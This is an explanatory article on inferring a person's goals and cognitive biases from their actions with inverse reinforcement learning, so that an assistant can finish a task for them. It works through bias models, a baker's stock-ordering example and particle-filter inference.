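# Inferring a biased person's reward from their actions and finishing the task for them

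## Watching a person, inferring what they want and taking over

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the inference of a person's goal from their behaviour. A reward function represents the goal by giving each step of a task a numerical value. An AI assistant can use IRL to finish a task that a person has started. It first watches the person begin the task unaided. From their actions, it then infers both what they want and how they err, since people plan imperfectly and often go wrong in the same way each time. The person then stops, and the assistant does the rest of the task, pursuing the person's goal without making their errors.

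De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, named this combination "IRL + automation". They used it as a baseline for an assistant that only gives advice, and the advice mostly did better in their experiments with simulated people. In one task, the simulated person manages a stock of goods for 50 time steps, and the assistant takes over after 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 of them. If it takes over at step 0, it has only its prior guesses to work from. It has no record of earlier attempts at the task, so it can learn about this particular person only from the few actions they take before the handover.

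The assistant infers what the person wants instead of asking, mostly because people are bad at answering. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, the distance to the car in front, the choice of lane, the nearness of pedestrians and much else, and a reward function would need an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng admit that they can drive competently but could not confidently write those weights down. Saying that a driver wants "personal happiness" is not enough, because a computer needs that happiness expressed as a function of things like lanes and distances. In practice, engineers often adjust the reward by hand until the machine behaves acceptably.

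De Peuter and Kaski consider design work, where the problem is worse. An architect knows how to design houses in general, but each house is for a different client, so there is no past behaviour from which to learn the particular goal. The architect also has biases. People can try to describe a goal, but they cannot report biases they are unaware of, so the assistant has to infer both.

### Why copying is not enough

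A simpler plan would be to record what the person does in each situation and train a program to do the same, without inferring their goal. According to Abbeel and Ng, most early work on learning from demonstrations did this. This is a poor fit for an assistant that is supposed to improve on the person, because the program also learns their mistakes. If a shopkeeper always buys too much stock, a program trained to copy them will too.

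Copying also gives little guidance in situations that the person never met. Traffic, for instance, never repeats itself exactly. In a 2004 test on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, Abbeel and Ng included a program that copied the demonstrator wherever it had seen the demonstrator act and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations to approach the demonstrator's performance than their own method did, which inferred a reward function and planned from that. (The demonstrator was itself a program that acted optimally, so there were no errors to copy.)

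Learning a reward function does not by itself remove the errors, though. Abbeel and Ng's method guarantees a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator, as judged by the demonstrator's own unknown reward, but not one that does much better. In a second experiment, one of the two drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. One style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars, crashing into any that were in the way. The learned driver also stayed in the middle lane, and scored 0.054 on a measure of collisions, against the human driver's 0.060. This counted as a success because the aim was to reproduce driving styles. But if the driver had hit those cars out of inattention, the method would have learned to drive the same way, because it had no way to represent that possibility. To leave the crashes out, an assistant needs a model of how the person's driving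 can differ from what the person wants.

### Decisions, rewards and probabilities

The standard model of a step-by-step task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and the person's action. These probabilities don't depend on how the person reached the current state. The process also has a starting state, or a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor, a number that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

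The last part of the description is the reward function. Researchers usually fix its general form in advance and leave some numbers in it, the reward parameters ω, to be inferred. In the driving example, ω would be the list of weights on collisions, lanes and so on, and inferring the reward function means finding those weights. De Peuter and Kaski assume that the assistant knows everything about the task except ω, including which states and actions are possible and how the world responds to each action.

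A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The best policy for a reward function collects the most reward on average over the whole task, with later rewards discounted. The value of an action, written Q, is the total reward a person can expect if they take that action now and then follow a given policy. This total includes later consequences, so leaving the motorway early may have the highest value despite being unpleasant, because it avoids a traffic jam ahead.

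People take the action with the highest value only some of the time, and the usual way to model this is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the action's value, so the worse an action is, the less likely the person is to take it. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two actions differ in value by 1, the person chooses between them at random when β = 0, picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1, and picks it about 95% of the time when β = 3. As β goes to infinity, the probability of picking the better one approaches 100%.

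Softmax choice models random slips around the best action, but not systematic errors such as a habit of expecting too much. To capture those, the model of the person needs bias parameters θ, which specify how the person's planning departs from optimal. The planner is the whole process, including biases, that turns a person's reward function into their policy.

All of this runs from wants to actions, and the assistant has to reason in the opposite direction. It does so with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an explanation after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability that the explanation gave to the observation. In symbols:

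P(θ, ω | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ, ω) × P(θ, ω)

Suppose a visitor to a city prefers either museums or parks, and the assistant initially considers both equally likely. The preferred kind of place is worth 1 more to the visitor than the other. With β = 1, a museum lover picks a museum 73% of the time and a park lover picks one 27% of the time. The assistant should therefore assign a 73% probability to the visitor preferring museums after seeing them choose a museum once, and 88% after seeing them do so twice. Such a calculation gives the posterior, which is the assistant's probabilities over θ and ω after it has seen the person act.

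### Where the method came from

The method combines parts that already existed. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) credits Stuart Russell with defining the inverse reinforcement learning problem in 1998. The first algorithms came from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to recover the reward function because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". When circumstances change, a copied policy may be useless, but the same reward function still determines what to do. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but even then many reward functions fit it equally well. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article from 2018, gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. As a rule of thumb,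 Ng and Russell chose the reward function that makes the observed policy stand out most clearly from the alternatives.

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng avoided this difficulty by requiring the assistant only to perform about as well as the demonstrator, which it can do without knowing which of the fitting reward functions is the true one. That is enough for an apprentice, but an assistant meant to correct the person has to know what the person wanted.

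Ramachandran and Amir used Bayes' rule to assign a probability to every candidate reward function instead of choosing one. They calculated how likely each observed action would be under each candidate by assuming softmax choice, so the demonstrator no longer had to be infallible. But their model still treated every mistake as a random slip. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) objected in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that human mistakes are more systematic. Their example is a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that allows only for random slips will predict the next cigarette very well, but will infer from the repeated smoking that the person values it. Evans and colleagues instead included false beliefs and a weakness for immediate rewards in their model of the person, and inferred these together with the preferences.

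Evans and Goodman's 2015 workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, added further biases and mental limits to the same framework, according to a project summary from the Future of Life Institute. Treating biased people as rational can do harm once somebody acts on the inferred goal. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2018) studied model decision makers driven by two systems, as behavioural economists use the term. Applying IRL to them as if they were rational could produce wrong goals and suggest interventions that left them worse off by their own standards.

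Earlier assistants inferred a person's reward function while helping, but they could account for a bias only if the designer knew of it beforehand. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant infers θ and ω together during the task. In "IRL + automation", it then plans the remaining steps using the person's reward function averaged over the posterior.

### The baker's order

One of De Peuter and Kaski's two tasks is stock-keeping, which they illustrate with a bakery that sells out of croissants before the end of the day. A much smaller version, with one product and one day at a time, is simple enough to work through by hand.

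A baker decides each evening how many loaves to order for the next day. Demand follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 20. Every leftover loaf costs her 1. Every missed sale costs her l, which covers the lost profit and the chance that a disappointed customer switches to a competitor for good. She has a sense of how much that matters to her but couldn't put a number on it. So l is the unknown part of her reward function, and in this example ω is just l. The cost of a leftover can be set to 1 because only the ratio of the two costs affects the best order.

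That order is the size at which adding one more loaf stops being worthwhile. Let F be the probability that demand will not exceed the order. The extra loaf is left over with probability F, which costs 1, and sold with probability 1 − F, which saves l. It is worth ordering as long as l × (1 − F) is greater than F, and the two sides are equal when F = l/(l + 1). The best order is therefore 100 + 20z, where z is the point at which the standard normal distribution function equals l/(l + 1). If a missed sale costs the same as a leftover loaf, then l = 1, F is one half, z is 0 and she should order 100. If a missed sale costs three times as much, F is three quarters and she should order about 113.

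Now suppose the baker misjudges demand and believes that its mean is 100 + 20θ. Then θ is her error in standard deviations, positive if she is an optimist and negative if she is a pessimist. De Peuter and Kaski give their simulated stock manager a bias of the same form. The baker reasons correctly from her mistaken mean and makes no random slips, so she orders 100 + 20(θ + z).

She orders 120. The assistant, which knows the true distribution of demand, can explain this in at least two ways. In explanation A, she is an optimist with θ = 1, who expects to sell 120 loaves on an average day, and she minds a missed sale as much as a leftover loaf, so l = 1 and z = 0. In explanation B, she sees demand exactly as it is, so θ = 0, but she minds a missed sale 5.3 times as much as a leftover loaf, so l = 5.3, l/(l + 1) is about 0.84 and z = 1. Both explanations give an order of 120. *Partial Identifiability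 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate) calls it one of the central difficulties of IRL that different preferences can lead to the same behaviour.

After the handover, the assistant places the order itself, using the true mean and the value of l it has inferred. It will order 100 if it believes A and 120 if it believes B.

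## How a person's biases are written into a decision model

The baker's assistant can attribute her order of 120 loaves to optimism only because someone included a number for optimism, θ, in the model of her. To recognise any other bias, such as impulsiveness, an assistant likewise needs a formula that turns each degree of the bias into a probability for each action. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) catalogues such formulas, each made by changing one part of the standard equation for perfect planning.

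### Changing the Bellman equation

The standard equation is the Bellman equation. It defines the value V of a state, meaning the total reward a person can expect from there on, in terms of the values of the states that can come next:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

When the person takes action a in state s, they move to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). There they receive the reward r, which depends on the parameters ω, and can expect a further V(s′), multiplied by the discount factor γ. Averaging this total by probability over all possible next states gives the action's value Q, and the maximum selects the best action. Since V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer starts from arbitrary values of V and applies the equation repeatedly until they converge.

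To model random slips, Chan and colleagues replace the maximum with an average that favours the better actions:

V(s) = Σ Q(s, a) exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

The person makes softmax choices, as before, but now also expects to make mistakes later. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, a perfect planner values the state at 1, while a person with β = 1 values it at 0.73. Such a person may take a longer route to avoid a path along a cliff edge.

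Other biases distort the probabilities. People often overestimate how far they can control random events, and Chan and colleagues represent this illusion of control by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

P̂(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ

With n = 1 the person has the probabilities right. As n grows, they become certain that the likeliest outcome will happen, and with n = 0 they treat every possible outcome as equally likely. Optimism instead inflates the probability of an outcome according to how good it is:

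P̂(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(θ × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)])

A positive θ models an optimist and a negative θ a pessimist. The two formulas can shift the same probability in opposite directions. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of winning 1 and otherwise wins nothing. An optimist with θ = 1 acts as if the chance of winning were 54%. Someone with an illusion of control of n = 3 acts as if it were 7%, because losing is the likelier outcome and the bias makes it seem even likelier.

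For loss aversion, Chan and colleagues leave the probabilities alone and replace each reward r with a distorted one:

f(r) = log(1 + r) for gains, and f(r) = −c × log(1 + |r|) for losses

The logarithm models people's insensitivity to scale, so a gain of 100 counts for less than twice as much as a gain of 10. The parameter c sets how much worse losses feel than gains of the same size. Suppose a coin toss wins 100 or loses 50. A person with c = 1 accepts the bet, because the gain feels like log 101, or 4.6, and the loss feels like log 51, or 3.9. A person with c = 2 feels the loss as 7.9 and refuses, although the bet gains 25 on average.

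The simplest model of short-sightedness lowers γ. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its weight when γ = 0.99 but only 0.1% when γ = 0.5, and at γ = 0 the person grabs whatever pays most immediately. Chan and colleagues also model a person who applies the Bellman equation only h times, and so ignores everything more than h steps ahead. Another change is to the sum of present and future reward. People sometimes judge an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasted, so this version replaces the sum with

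max{r, (1 − α)r + αV(s′)}

When α is close to 1, the person pursues the highest single reward along the way instead of the largest total.

Chan and colleagues used these formulas to simulate biased people because an experimenter cannot assign a bias to a volunteer or look up the volunteer's true reward function.

### Changing one's mind as the date approaches

The Bellman equation multiplies a reward by the same factor γ for each step of delay. If a person who discounts this way would wait from day 30 to day 31 for an extra $10, they would also wait from today to tomorrow for it. Many people would wait in the first case but not the second, so Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at delay d a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the weight falls.

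Let k = 1 and measure the delay in days. A person who can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100. If the same offer is for day 30 or day 31, they compare 100/31 = 3.23 with 110/32 = 3.44 and plan to wait for the $110. The two options are equally attractive nine days before the first payment. After that the $100 looks better, and on day 30 the person takes it. (Chan and colleagues have a hyperbolic version of the Bellman equation too, which divides r + V(s′) by 1 + kV(s′). But it applies the same rule at every step, so a person who follows it never changes their mind about this offer as the date approaches.)

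The weight alone does not determine what the person does, because a plan also depends on what they expect to do later. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive planner, who expects their future self to weigh things as they do today, from a sophisticated planner, who foresees the change of mind. Both work out the expected utility (EU) of an action at delay d from the same recursion, and both make softmax choices:

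EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, d))

The E stands for an average over the next state s′ and the next action a′. The planners differ only in how they predict a′:

Naive: a′ is drawn from P(a′ | s′, d + 1)

Sophisticated: a′ is drawn from P(a′ | s′, 0)

When the time comes to act, the delay is always 0, so only the sophisticated planner has predicted correctly.

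Suppose a bank offers today to lock in the later payment for a $2 fee, leaving $108 on day 31, which is worth 108/32 = 3.38 today. The naive planner expects to wait for the full $110, worth 3.44, so they decline the offer and end up taking $100 on day 30. The sophisticated planner knows that without the contract they will take the $100, worth 3.23, so they sign. In the restaurant episodes that Evans and colleagues used to test the model, the sophisticated planner takes a detour around a tempting shop instead of paying a fee.

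People also make mistakes because they have the facts wrong. Evans and colleagues represent a person's beliefs as a probability distribution p(s) over possible states of the world. The person updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after each observation, then averages expected utility over it. The person's reasoning is sound but may start from a false belief. A man who drives across town to a shop that closed last week is acting sensibly if he is 95% sure it is open. A model without p(s) could explain the trip only as a slip or as something he did because he likes the drive.

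In this model, θ contains k, the type of planner, and the initial beliefs. Evans and colleagues infer β along with all three. They write the decision maker as a short computer program, so they can add a bias by editing a line or two.

### Planning on a distorted copy of the task

False beliefs and distorted probabilities have something in common: the person plans competently for a task slightly different from the real one. De Peuter and Kaski build their general model on this idea. Call the real task E and the person's version of it Ê. The person works out the value Q̂ of each action in Ê and then makes a softmax choice in E:

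P(a | s, θ, ω) ∝ p(a) × exp(β × Q̂(s, a; θ, ω))

The factor p(a) accounts for a habit or other leaning towards some actions before the person considers their value. Ê can differ from E in how the world responds or in which actions seem available. De Peuter and Kaski model optimism about demand as a difference in how the world responds, and a designer's reluctance to make large changes as a difference in which actions seem available.

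In stock-keeping, ω holds the profit on each product, the cost of storing it and the cost of a missed sale, while θ determines how Ê differs from E. After the handover the assistant plans on E, so it keeps what the modeller put into ω and discards what is in θ. It therefore matters where the modeller puts each parameter. Chan and colleagues note that a loss-averse person acts exactly like an unbiased person whose rewards are f(r). The assistant will accept the coin toss on the person's behalf if c is in θ, but will refuse it, as the person would have, if c is in ω.

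Hyperbolic discounting doesn't fit neatly into Ê, which has a fixed discount factor. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) avoids this problem by giving the person their own model of the task and their own rule for adding up rewards over time. The paper simulates people who discount hyperbolically and people who misjudge probabilities.

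More recent work treats limited attention as a distortion of the task. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who notices only some of the objects on the road and plans as though the rest were not there. The driver settles on a set C of objects to notice before setting off, with probability

P(C) ∝ exp(value of planning with C − number of objects in C + θ × number of ice patches in C)

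The first term gives a reward for noticing whatever matters, and the second subtracts a penalty for the effort of noticing anything. A driver with a strongly negative θ ignores ice, perhaps because they have spent years in a warm place. Traffic cones and parked cars have their own weights. From the driving of 1,000 simulated drivers, Banerjee and colleagues recovered the weights on ice and cones well. They recovered the weight on parked cars less well because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers notice parked cars almost regardless of their bias.

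They also tried leaving attention out of the model and fitting a bonus for driving over ice to explain a driver who ignores it. The best-fitting model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver did not like ice, and no bonus they tried reproduced the behaviour. But apart from that bonus, they assumed the reward function was known, and they have not yet tested the method on human drivers.

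### Wrong beliefs about how actions work

A person can also be wrong about what their own actions do, like a driver who brakes too late on an icy road. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, put this into the Bellman equation by replacing the true transition probabilities with T, the ones the person believes in. They also replace the maximum with a smooth approximation to it:

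Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The person makes softmax choices with β = 1, and θ is the set of parameters that determine T. To estimate θ, Reddy and colleagues watch the person perform training tasks whose rewards are known, and look for the T that makes the observed actions most likely. One training task is not enough, because if the person is trying to reach a flag, a belief that every action leads straight to the flag would explain anything they do. Several tasks with different flags rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the behaviour in all of them. It also helps to assume that the person expects only results that some real action could produce, as if they had merely mixed up the buttons.

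Reddy and colleagues then tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the training tasks. Unassisted players crashed often and flew as though they underestimated gravity. Consistent with that impression, the fitted T had a slower game speed than the real game. For each button a player pressed, the assistant calculated where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would actually take it closest to there.

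With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results are good evidence that the fitted beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that they were the players' actual beliefs, which nobody could check. The assisted craft also flew 30% more slowly on average, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity.

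The assistant in this study never had to infer what the players wanted, but Reddy and colleagues did infer rewards in a simulated grid world. They first estimated the simulated person's beliefs on tasks with known rewards, then used those beliefs to infer an unknown reward. This two-stage method worked where ordinary IRL failed. A variant of an existing method that estimates beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The assistant in "IRL + automation" faces a harder problem because it gets no training tasks with known rewards.

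Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, later estimated a person's preferences and their beliefs about a robot's abilities together, using a different kind of evidence, the person's ratings of the robot. They give the example of a vacuum cleaner that skips the living room because it cannot clean hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this will give it a low rating, and a program that assumes the owner does know will misjudge what the owner wants. In a user study, they used the robot's appearance to mislead people about what it could do. Their method recovered the participants' true preferences, while methods that assumed correct beliefs could infer the opposite preferences.

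### Limited planning

Even someone with no false beliefs can fail because the task is too hard to think through. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) point out in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that softmax choice handles this badly, because it makes the probability of a mistake depend on how much reward the mistake loses and not on how hard it is to see. Suppose a person who prefers an orange star to a blue one walks to the orange star when the way is obvious, but settles for blue in a maze where the path is just as long but harder to find. Softmax choice predicts the same behaviour in both cases because the values of the two stars are the same.

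A fixed horizon of h steps works poorly when the only reward comes at the end, since a person who looks only five steps ahead would see nothing worth pursuing. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models a person who searches for a while, heads for the most promising position found so far and then plans again from there. The length of each search follows a negative binomial distribution. In the paper's main setting, the person has a 95% chance of continuing after each position they examine and stops the second time they fail to continue, which gives about 38 positions on average. A rough estimate of the distance to the goal guides the search, so the person can make progress without seeing the end. They can also make planning mistakes, such as using their only key on the nearest door and learning too late that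 they needed two keys.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran two small pilots with real people in 2020. In one, 8 people watched ten recorded paths, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged the walker's goal. The algorithm's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.89, against 0.51 for IRL with softmax choice. In the other, 5 people did the tasks themselves. Three quarters of the way through, the algorithm's top guess was the person's true goal 79% of the time with three possible goals and 73% of the time with five. The algorithm used fixed settings for how long people search and did not measure any individual's limits. A later version of the model, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), assumes the person makes softmax choices based on the estimated cost of reaching the goal.

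Jacob and colleagues do measure the limits. They treat the amount of computation b that a person spends on a decision as an unknown, and average over it:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, b, ω)

The bias parameters θ are the probabilities P(b) of each search length b, and they are estimated separately for each person or group. Many search methods improve their answer step by step, so one long run also produces the answers that shorter runs would give. With these methods, there is no need to run a separate search for each b.

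In 2023, Jacob and colleagues tested the method on five simulated people in simulated mazes. It recovered their budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their next moves, against 20% for softmax choice, but the simulated people followed the same model that the method was fitting. The gain was much smaller with real people. In records of human chess games, the method predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for the best existing alternative. As expected, the estimated budgets were higher for stronger players and for games with more time per move. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, so the chess data tested only whether the method could measure a person's limits once their goal was known.

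How much behaviour reveals about these limits depends on the task, because a shallow planner and a deep one will take the same path through an easy maze. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) gives a method for choosing environments where they behave differently, but an assistant that watches someone start their own task can't choose the environment.

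Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer people's reward function and planning limits together from their behaviour. Their model has the same form as that of Jacob and colleagues, except that b is the number of steps a person looks ahead and its probabilities depend on the state, so a pedestrian can plan fewer steps ahead when a car is close. They fitted the model to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. On episodes held back for testing, it predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard IRL method that assumes people plan all the way ahead. A program that only copied the participants predicted more than either method, at 69% and 79%, but it does not estimate what they wanted.

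The new model changed the inferred rewards much less than it changed the predictions. Its rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, nearly as high as the correlation between repeated runs of the new model. Nobody knows the participants' true reward functions, so the study cannot show whether the new model's rewards are closer to them.

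## Inferring reward and bias together from observed actions

To work back from a person's actions to θ and ω, the assistant tries many combinations of the two and calculates how probable each one makes the actions it has seen. If the person took actions a₁ to aₙ in states s₁ to sₙ, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ, ω | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(θ, ω) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ, ω) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, θ, ω)

The first factor is the prior, and the other factors come from the model of the person. The formula leaves out the probability of the world's response to each action because it depends only on the state and the action, so it is the same for every combination of reward and bias. The assistant can update one action at a time, using the posterior after each action as the prior for the next.

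The result is a joint posterior, which assigns a probability to each combination of θ and ω. Separate probabilities for θ and ω would lose information, because the two usually depend on each other. If the baker orders 120 loaves, she may be an optimist or hate to miss a sale, but probably not both, since she would then have ordered more.

### One update for the baker

Now suppose the baker, who has so far made no random slips, can order only 110, 120 or 130 loaves and makes softmax choices with β = 0.5. Her assistant considers only the two earlier explanations and initially gives each a 50% probability. Explanation A is that she is an optimist (θ = 1, l = 1), and B is that she is a realist who hates to miss a sale (θ = 0, l = 5.3).

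The assistant first needs the cost that the baker expects from each order. Her decision is an example of the newsvendor problem. Its expected cost, as *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) sets out, is the cost of a leftover times the average number of leftovers, plus the cost of a missed sale times the average number of missed sales. When demand follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, these averages are

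average leftovers = 20 × [zΦ(z) + φ(z)]

average missed sales = average leftovers − 20z

Here z is the distance from her believed mean to her order, in standard deviations, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z.

Under A she believes that mean demand is 120, so for an order of 110, z is −0.5. She expects 3.96 leftovers and 13.96 missed sales, at a total cost of 17.9. Under B she believes that the mean is 100, so z is +0.5 and the two numbers swap places. Each missed sale now costs 5.3, which brings the total to 34.9. The other orders work out in the same way:

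| Order | Expected cost under A | Probability under A | Expected cost under B | Probability under B | Probability of A after this order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 17.9 | 0.21 | 34.9 | 0.08 | 72% |
| 120 | 16.0 | 0.57 | 30.5 | 0.76 | 43% |
| 130 | 17.9 | 0.21 | 33.7 | 0.15 | 58% |

The probabilities come from the softmax rule, with value equal to minus the cost. Under A, an order of 110 costs 1.95 more than an order of 120, so it is exp(−0.5 × 1.95) = 0.38 times as likely. Under B, it costs 4.42 more and is 0.11 times as likely. The probability that she orders 110 is 0.215 under A and 0.083 under B, so if she does, the assistant raises the probability of A from 50% to 0.215/(0.215 + 0.083), or 72%.

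An order of 130 also favours A. The baker has more to lose under B, so she orders something other than 120 on only 24% of evenings, compared with 43% under A. Her favourite order is 120 under both explanations, so the assistant can tell them apart only by her slips, and its answer depends on having assumed the right β. If she orders 110 on the first evening and 120 on the next two, the probability of A rises from 50% to 72%, then falls to 66% and 59%.

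### The cost of simulating every candidate

The baker's assistant only had to calculate six costs. In a longer task, the assistant has to simulate how each candidate person would plan to work out how likely that person was to take the observed actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL together with the branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of choices, and both fields face this computational burden. One pass of the Bellman equation takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 10 actions and 10,000 states, one pass for one candidate takes about a billion operations.

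The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe each state. A shop that keeps up to 50 units of each of three products has about 130,000 possible combinations of stock, and a fourth product raises that to nearly 7 million.

De Peuter and Kaski's second task is too big to solve exactly, even for one candidate. A simulated tourist plans a day trip by choosing among 100 sights. The reward parameters ω include which of 20 topics interest the tourist and how much they are willing to pay for admission. Some tourists also have an anchoring bias and won't consider adding a sight more than 500 metres from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski estimate each candidate tourist's choices with a 500-iteration search that looks at most three changes ahead. With about 1,000 candidates and 30 observed choices, the assistant may need about 30,000 searches,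 although reusing stored results saves some work. In their 2022 experiments, inference took an average of almost seven hours of processor time per simulated tourist, and planning the trip after a handover took 37 minutes.

IRL can run on a very large scale when it has far more data than one person's first few actions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project that estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips.

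### Choosing which candidates to try

The assistant cannot try every possible value of θ and ω. One solution is a grid, which allows a limited number of values for each unknown and tries every combination. Evans and colleagues used a grid for the utilities, the beliefs, the discounting strength k and β. Before seeing any actions, they treated all values within fixed limits as equally likely. Their program then calculated the posterior exactly at the grid points using dynamic programming, which stores the answers to recurring subproblems. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Ten values for each of six unknowns make a million combinations, and the tourist's 20 yes-or-no interests make slightly more than a million, even without budgets or biases.

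De Peuter and Kaski instead used a weighted particle filter, which tries a random sample of combinations. Each sampled combination is a particle. Gellert and Schlögl (2018), in *Parameter Learning and Change Detection Using a Particle Filter With Accelerated Adaptation*, describe the basic procedure for unknowns that stay fixed:

1. Draw N particles at random and give each a weight of 1/N.
2. After each observation, multiply every particle's weight by the probability that it gave to that observation.
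3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

The weights then serve as the posterior. The baker's update followed the same steps with two particles, though nobody drew those at random.

De Peuter and Kaski used 1,024 particles for the day trip and never refreshed them, so the assistant could consider only the combinations drawn at the start. They used the same kind of filter for stock-keeping, with 2,048 particles.

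### Confident and wrong

Usually, no particle will match the true combination exactly. A simulated tourist has each of the 20 interests with a probability of 30%, so six on average. For a tourist with exactly six, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of 1,024 random particles has the same list. The closest particle usually gets two or three topics wrong. Stock-keeping has only five unknowns, the bias θ and four reward parameters (one product's profit is fixed), but each can take any value within a range. If 2,048 particles were spread evenly, they would cover fewer than five values of each unknown.

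A near miss does harm mainly because the assistant becomes sure of it. The third step makes the weights add up to 1 even if every particle predicts badly, so the weight gradually moves to whichever particle predicts least badly. If one particle makes each observed action 20% more probable than the next-best particle does, then after 30 actions it has 237 times as much weight, whether or not it is close to the truth.

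The same thing can happen with the baker. Suppose she is a mild pessimist (θ = −0.34) who minds a missed sale ten times as much as a leftover loaf. This combination also makes 120 her favourite order. Over 30 evenings she would typically order 120 loaves on 24 of them, 130 on four and 110 on two. An assistant that considers only A and B will then be 98% sure of B. It will believe that a missed sale costs her 5.3 when it costs her 10, and will order 120 loaves for her when 127 would be best. The assistant is this sure only because the true explanation is not among its candidates. If it had included that explanation as a third candidate with the same prior probability, it would have divided its belief almost equally between that explanation and B.

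De Peuter and Kaski saw signs of this in the day trip. Late in the task, every method they compared had low uncertainty about the tourist's reward but high error in the inferred reward. They attribute this to particles that could not cover all the possible reward functions, and so call the reward function "technically mis-specified". The anchoring bias was much easier to infer because a tourist either has it or doesn't, so about half of the particles have it right from the start. The version of their assistant that gives advice inferred this bias with 95% accuracy after two interactions.

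More particles help, but the number required quickly becomes impractical. According to *The Extended Parameter Filter* (Erol, Li and colleagues, 2013), the number needed for at least one particle to start near the truth grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters. Many particle filters also discard particles with little weight and copy the heavy ones. This works well for tracking something that moves, such as a vehicle, because its movement spreads the copies out again. If the unknowns are fixed, the copies stay identical, and eventually only one set of values is left, which is very unlikely to be correct.

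Statisticians have several ways to refresh the particles. The simplest is to nudge each one at random after every observation, so that the filter can reach values it did not start with. But as Gellert and Schlögl note, this treats a fixed quantity as though it drifted, which makes the estimate less accurate. Another way is to draw new values that fit everything observed so far. The assistant would then have to simulate each new candidate's planning at every step the person has already taken, which might be feasible for thirty steps.

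In some models, a few running totals summarise all the past observations. A toy experiment in *Bayesian Methods for the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) compared a filter that uses such totals with one that only reweights its original particles. The second filter's weights soon collapsed onto a few particles, while the first kept a diverse set. A model with such a summary will rarely fit a person who plans by searching ahead.

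Another option is to look for only the single most probable setting instead of the full posterior. In a 2025 experiment, Banerjee and colleagues did this with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results so far to decide which setting to try next. They simulated 215 drivers with different attention biases in traffic scenes taken from real recordings, and the method recovered the biases reliably. But it had 80 drives from each driver, whereas an assistant in "IRL + automation" sees only the beginning of one task. With so little evidence, a single best guess would not show how many other explanations fit almost as well.

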